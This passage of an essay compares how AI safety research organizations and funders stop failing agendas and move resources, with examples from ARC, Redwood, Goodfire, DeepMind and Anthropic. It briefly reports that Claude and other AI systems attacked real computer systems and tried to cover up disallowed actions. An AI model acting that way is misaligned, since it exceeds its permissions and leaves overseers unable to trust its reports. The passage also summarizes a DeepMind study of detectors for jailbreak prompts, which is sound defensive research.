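(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 2.7%

When the team reaches the milestone, the chance rises to about 31%. The milestone would be a good basis for a stopping rule, although the rule would still end one good agenda in five.

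Now suppose that a team with the right agenda would reach the milestone only 40% of the time. Missing it lowers the chance that the agenda is right from 10% to about 7.7%, which is too small a drop to justify closing an institute. Closing after a miss would also shut down 60% of the teams with the right agenda. Theoretical research is often like this, because a correct idea can produce nothing for years. In 2022, ARC's researchers expected significant progress within six months. If they had treated that forecast as a strict deadline, they might have stopped before they reached matching sampling.

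A missed date should therefore lead to a serious review, not automatic closure. It would help to include someone from outside the organization, since the staff have the most to lose and the most faith in the agenda. Christiano said in *Returning to ARC* that ARC's agenda would be his main focus for six months from August 2026. ARC could publish now what it expects to explain by February 2027, then report whether it succeeded.

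Measurement may matter more than the rule, but it only helps if the people in charge are willing to act on the results. Redwood's researchers built a way to score explanations while they still believed in interpretability, and the scores helped change their minds. Their earlier project also had a clear target, but they judged it a success before they had come close to meeting it.

### Organizations that plan to close

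Founders can also set up a focused research organization, which exists to finish one task and then closes. Everyone knows this from the start, so nobody has to defend the agenda to keep the organization open. Closing on schedule doesn't count as a failure, so the staff can be more honest about how the work went.

This suits tasks with an obvious end, such as building a test or dataset that other researchers need. For example, ARC could have given such an organization the job of explaining every network in AlgZoo. It suits ARC as a whole much less, because nobody knows how long it would take to explain a model with trillions of parameters, or whether it can be done.

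A closing date also does little to stop a project that fails halfway through. If a funder provides all the money at the start, the staff are in much the same position as the small drug companies with plenty of cash, and may carry on until the end. Such a project would also need a review partway through.

The larger disadvantage is that closing breaks up the team. If Redwood had closed when its leaders lost faith in interpretability at the end of 2022, its researchers would have gone elsewhere before they found AI control. Shlegeris says the first AI control project went unusually quickly and well, and he isn't sure why. Part of the reason may be that he and Greenblatt had already made many of their mistakes. A team like that would do better to set a date for reviewing its agenda than for closing the organization.

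## Who moves resources better, directors or funders?

When a review finds that an agenda is no longer worth pursuing, someone has to move its people and money to a better one. The director of a multi-agenda organization can do this directly. Among single-agenda organizations, a funder has to do it, by ending one group's funding and starting another's. If funders do this well, they can support a range of agendas while each organization concentrates on one.

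### The odds don't depend on who holds the bets

Suppose four agendas each have an independent 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, whether one organization runs all four or four organizations run one each. If the agendas all succeed or fail together, the chance is 10% in both cases. Running all four in one organization improves these odds only if the agendas help each other or the director moves resources well.

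Krakovna (2017) argued in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* that the field as a whole should diversify. Researchers have to guess what future AI systems will be like, so different teams should work from different assumptions. On this view, an agenda is worth funding if it covers a reasonable assumption that others neglect. MIRI's research, for example, was controversial but relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. Krakovna also suggested that grantmakers could screen proposals for quality and then choose among the good ones by lottery.

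But the comparison with investing is loose. Investors diversify to avoid large losses and accept a lower average return in exchange. A funder trying to prevent a catastrophe should spread money only if that raises the total chance of success. In the example, putting all four teams on one agenda would be better if it raised that agenda's chance of success from 10% to more than 34%. This could happen if the agenda is useless until it is complete and one team could never complete it. Otherwise, a fourth team probably adds less than the first one did.

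In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Hobbhahn (2023) wanted funders to support many more small groups. Hobbhahn, who had recently started Apollo Research, suggested giving groups of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 per person to try an agenda for about a year. If the agenda failed, the group could close and its members could take what they had learned to another organization. Hobbhahn thought this kind of money should go to projects such as Hoogland's work on singular learning theory, just before Timaeus launched. A five-person group would cost $0.5 million to $1.5 million, so Resolution's base grant of $108 million could pay for at least 72 of them for a year.

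### Why a field needs some stubborn researchers

Moving people quickly can be a mistake, because an agenda may look dead when it isn't. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this problem with a computer model of scientists who choose between two methods. Each scientist uses the method that looks better, then learns from their own results and those of some colleagues. A method that nobody uses produces no new evidence, so an early mistake about it can last.

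For example, suppose one method succeeds 80% of the time and the other 75%, but a scientist starts out thinking that the better one succeeds only 25% of the time. The scientist uses the other method, gets the 75% success rate they expected, and never discovers the mistake.

In Zollman's simulations, groups in which everyone saw all the results chose the worse method more often than groups in which each scientist heard from only two others. When the better method happened to produce a run of poor results, the whole group saw them and dropped it. When scientists had very strong initial opinions, however, the groups that shared everything did best, because their members kept testing unpopular methods for longer.

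Research on stomach ulcers went wrong in a similar way. In 1954 a doctor found no bacteria in samples from more than 1,000 patients, using a stain that doesn't show the relevant kind well. Most researchers then stopped looking for a bacterial cause for over 20 years. The two scientists who eventually established a bacterial cause won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

Stubbornness has to come with open communication, though. In the model, stubborn scientists who saw few of each other's results often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds. This suggests that funders should support some groups that believe strongly in their agendas, but expect them to publish. ARC comes close to this. MIRI believed strongly in its project from 2017 but kept it private. Resolution's teams, by contrast, talk so often that one disappointing result could discourage all of them, though its opinionated directors are a useful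 safeguard against this.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) tested Zollman's claim about communication under a wider range of conditions and found that it often fails. Sharing less helps mainly when the problem is hard, and it makes the group much slower to reach an answer. Alignment is probably hard enough for sharing less to help, but researchers may not have the extra time. This is a good objection to withholding results from researchers, but a weaker objection to funding a few stubborn researchers who can see all the evidence.

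### Four teams and 36 months

The numbers in this example are invented. Four equal teams each have their own agenda and 36 months to work. At month 12, two of the agendas prove dead. The aim is to maximize team-months on live agendas, where a team-month is one team working for one month.

The two teams whose agendas survive contribute 2 × 36 = 72 team-months in any case. If all four teams work for one director, who takes 2 months to move the other two, each of those two has 22 months left. The total is 72 + 2 × 22 = 116 team-months.

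If the teams are separate organizations, a funder has to end two grants and find other people to pay. Suppose this takes 9 months. The redirected money then buys 15 months of work from each of two teams, for a total of 72 + 2 × 15 = 102. The separate organizations would need to be about 14% more productive to match the director, since 116 / 102 ≈ 1.14. They might be, if focus helps them recruit better people or waste less time on coordination.

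The result changes a good deal when one assumption changes at a time:

| Assumption changed | Director | Funder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 116 | 102 |
| The director's moved staff work at 70% of normal productivity | 102.8 | 102 |
| The funder needs only 6 weeks | 116 | 117 |
| Single-agenda groups hide failure for a year, and the funder then needs 9 months | 116 | 78 |
| The director shields weak teams for a year | 92 | 102 |

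Each month of delay wastes two team-months, whether the director or the funder causes it. The director can act seven months sooner than the slower funder, but loses that advantage by shielding weak teams for more than seven months.

The example counts only time, which favors the director, because a director can move people only to the organization's own live agendas, while a funder can choose from the whole field. The director gets 44 redirected months and the nine-month funder gets 30, so the funder would match the director if this wider choice made each of the funder's months about 47% more useful.

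### Which of these delays are realistic?

The six-week figure comes from Resolution, which reports that six weeks passed between its first conversation with Coefficient Giving and confirmation of the $160 million grant. This is impressive, but it is one case and probably a favorable one, since the founders had strong reputations and Coefficient Giving already knew Timaeus. The founders also still had to hire most of their staff. The Alignment Project took about seven months from its launch in July 2025 to announce its 60 grants. At that speed, the funder in the example would reach 106 team-months.

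The length of existing grants may matter more than how quickly a funder can approve new ones. Open Philanthropy's 2022 grant to ARC covered two years. If the two failed groups in the example had two-year grants and kept working on their old agendas, the funder couldn't reuse the money until month 24. Even if replacements were ready that day, the total would be only 96. Shorter grants would free the money sooner, but researchers working on hard theoretical problems need some security.

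A funder could also plausibly learn of a failure a year late, since evidence suggests that single-agenda organizations tend to abandon failing agendas late. The delay would more likely come from overoptimism than concealment. A funder depends largely on what grantees report, while a director can read drafts and talk to researchers every day. This is probably the director's largest advantage, though it would be much smaller with a group as open about its problems as ARC.

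The pivot penalty makes the 70% figure reasonable, but the table applies it only to the director. If the funder also has to pay people who are new to a subject, the funder's total falls from 102 to 93. The near tie therefore requires a supply of experts who already know the live agendas and need money. Resolution's founders say experienced researchers are scarce. In 2023 Hobbhahn guessed that there were 2 to 20 times as many capable people as places for them, but the higher figure included people who would need up to six months and decent mentoring before they could contribute.

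Now suppose the director shields weak teams for six months, then takes two months to move them. The funder learns of the failures six months late and needs three months to act. Either way, people who change subjects work at 70% productivity. The director gets 94.4 team-months and the funder gets 93, so the choice between them hardly matters under moderate assumptions like these. Either one has a large advantage only if the other is unusually slow.

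### Do company headquarters pick winners?

Economists have studied how well directors move resources in companies with several divisions. Stein (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources*, argues that a company's headquarters, unlike a bank, can take money from one division and give it to another because it controls them. Stein calls this "winner-picking". A funder of independent nonprofits is in roughly the bank's position.

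Winner-picking can be valuable even if the company can't raise any extra money. Suppose two teams each have an independent 50% chance of turning out to be promising. Each extra $1 million produces 4 units of progress in a promising team and 1 unit in a weak one. If each team gets $1 million, the average is 2.5 units per million. Both teams are weak only a quarter of the time, so if a director waits to see which teams are promising and gives them all the money, the average rises to 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 1 = 3.25, which is 30% more progress from the same $2 million.

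However, *The Cost of Diversity* (Rajan, Servaes and Zingales, 2000) found that headquarters can also move money to the wrong divisions. The study used 108,050 observations from 1979 to 1993, each covering one business segment of a company in one year. According to NBER's *The Diversification Discount and Inefficient Investment* (1998), diversified companies were worth on average 9.6% less than the values of single-business companies would suggest, though some were worth more. The discount alone doesn't prove that diversifying did harm, because weaker companies may be more likely to diversify. But companies were also worth less when their divisions' opportunities, weighted by size, were more unequal.

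Rajan and colleagues explain this with a model of two divisions. Each can make an investment that helps the whole company or one that mainly helps itself. For example, the handbag and perfume divisions of a luxury brand can both protect its reputation, or one can cut quality to increase its own profits. Managers are more tempted to be selfish when the divisions have very different resources and prospects. Headquarters can persuade them to cooperate, but only by moving money from the division with better opportunities to the other.

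This could easily happen at Resolution, because its founders want teams with different methods to work on shared problems. Suppose the learning theory team is getting strong results while the philosophy team is still looking for an agenda. The philosophers could either help the others decide what a model should be like or write papers that would impress a university. To get them to help, Irving might have to give them more resources than their own results justify.

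Lobbying can lead to the same outcome. In Scharfstein and Stein's *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*, division managers pursue their own advantage and headquarters has to buy them off. Because headquarters answers to investors, it may give them larger budgets instead of cash, and stronger divisions end up subsidizing weaker ones. Irving also answers to a funder, and could probably offer an unhappy director extra computing power more easily than a large raise.

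Even a director who always moves money to the right place can do some harm. *Reallocation of Corporate Resources and Managerial Incentives in Internal Capital Markets* (Brusco and Panunzi, 2005) assumes that managers like having money to manage. Managers who know they might lose it have less reason to work hard, and the lost effort can outweigh the gain from moving the money. This gives some support to Irving's wish to avoid sudden cuts.

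Stein concludes that headquarters may sometimes do better with a small, focused set of projects, and Rajan and colleagues predict that headquarters will transfer money well when divisions are similar. But any portfolio of similar agendas gives little protection, since they are likely to fail together. The more the agendas differ, the harder it is for a director to compare them and move money between them. FAR.AI's leaders can test two lie detectors on the same data, but nobody has a common scale for a theorem about debate and an essay on what honesty means for a model. Funders have the same difficulty, although they don't need the group that loses money to keep cooperating with the group that gains it.

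### Two responses to sparse autoencoders

A disappointing result in interpretability offers a comparison between a team inside a large company and a single-agenda organization. Google DeepMind's interpretability team and Goodfire had both put effort into sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers hoped each entry would match a concept people could recognize. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* called SAEs the most successful tools of their kind so far, and DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on them.

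In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind reported how well SAEs did at a practical task, detecting harmful requests. Some of the requests included jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The researchers trained detectors on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. They compared detectors that used a few SAE entries with an ordinary linear probe, which uses all of the model's activity at one layer. They expected the SAE detectors to do better on unfamiliar jailbreaks, since a detector limited to a few concepts should be less likely to learn irrelevant details.

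Instead, the linear probe did better on the unfamiliar data, scoring more than 0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The SAE detectors were almost perfect on familiar data but did worse on unfamiliar data. SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its dataset. Only the harmless examples included questions, so a detector could use question marks as a shortcut. But other researchers had found similar flaws with simpler methods.

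The team gave SAE research a lower priority. Its researchers said their own experiment wouldn't have been enough to justify this, but several other groups had reported similarly disappointing results. They planned to compare different versions of a model, study models trained to deceive, and interpret models that reason at length. Later the team also gave up complete reverse engineering of neural networks as its main goal. It now prefers practical tasks with measurable results and tries to learn within about two weeks whether a new direction is working.

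In 2025, Goodfire's researchers also described the limits of SAEs. *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* explains that larger SAEs keep dividing a model's activity into finer concepts without settling on one correct set. SAEs also examine only the activity passing through a model, which is like studying a program's variables without reading its code. Goodfire therefore turned to decomposing the model's weights, the approach Lee Sharkey had worked on at Apollo. Filan (2025), in *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, introduces Sharkey as best known for early work on SAEs.

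The 2025 method worked on toy networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues decomposed a small language model with 67 million parameters. They understood some of the parts well enough to edit by hand how the model predicts emoticons. The model in DeepMind's test had 9 billion parameters, over 100 times as many.

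Other Goodfire researchers tried to repair the older approach. Each entry in an SAE's dictionary is a straight line, but networks often store information along curves. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* finds that a single line captures only part of such a curve. TechTalks' *Why Goodfire’s block-sparse featurizers are a breakthrough in AI interpretability* (2026) describes a replacement in which each entry can have several dimensions. Goodfire's *Neural Geometry* (2026), a series of posts, also describes how a language model adds numbers by manipulating circular representations of them.

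DeepMind's team changed its goals, while Goodfire kept its goal and changed its methods. Each made the easier choice, since DeepMind could employ the same researchers on other problems, but Goodfire could hardly abandon interpretability without becoming a different company. Goodfire drew the conclusion that least threatened its commitment to interpretability, but it didn't hide the failure, which counts against assuming that a single-agenda group will conceal bad news for a year.

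Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued that even a perfect SAE might not have beaten the linear probe in DeepMind's test, so the result was more evidence of the limits of interpretability in general than of a problem with SAEs. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, finding uses for them shouldn't be so hard. If Marks is right, the result is worse for Goodfire than for DeepMind, because better decomposition methods wouldn't remove the problem. Marks still thinks interpretability could help people oversee a model's reasoning when they have no data that isolates the reasoning they are worried about. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga argues that researchers who now dismiss SAEs are overcorrecting.

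The wider question is still open. In October 2026 Goodfire's Cammarata published a post arguing that neural networks are more orderly than researchers believed. One example is a neuron that responds to both cars and cats (Newsroom America, 2026). Researchers had taken such neurons as a sign of hopeless complexity, but Cammarata says this one detects a V shape that both share. Chris Potts of Stanford called the post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

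Hilton's criticism is notable because ARC also needs networks to have structure that someone can extract. Nobody can yet tell whether Goodfire's researchers are like Zollman's scientists, whose stubbornness was useful, or like the drug company managers who kept going too long.

### When every director moves the same way

Resolution's founders believe that most safety research at AI companies has "collapsed into too few total bets". They say that even someone who joins a company to pursue a different approach may find it hard to resist urgent work on systems that fall short of superintelligence.

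A recent change at Anthropic gives this some support. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey, a member of the company's interpretability team, writes that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to decompose models and fully understand them. Over the past year, it has shifted substantially toward work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

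Lindsey gives good reasons for the change. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people may catch less by reading what a model writes. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and interpretability researchers can help find out why.

DeepMind's team had already made a similar move, so two leading interpretability teams at rival companies have turned from the same long-term goal toward practical work. Each decision was sensible, but directors who read the same papers and face the same emergencies are likely to move people to the same agendas. The faster they move people, the sooner a neglected agenda runs out of researchers. This is what happened in Zollman's groups that shared everything. The worked example leaves out this drawback because everyone in it knows which agendas are dead.

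"Collapsed" may still be too strong. Anthropic's team continues to do basic research on how models think and generalize, and two interpretability teams can't represent all the safety work at AI companies. Resolution's founders also have an interest in the claim, since it helps justify their independence.

Funders can narrow the field too. Coefficient Giving has supported four of the six organizations in this comparison, so if it changed its mind, several agendas could be affected at once. But a funder can keep paying for an unpopular agenda more easily than a director can, because the director has to refuse colleagues who want the same money and computing power. At the top of Hobbhahn's range, $1.5 million, less than 1% of Resolution's grant, would pay for five people to spend a year on an agenda that the large companies had dropped.
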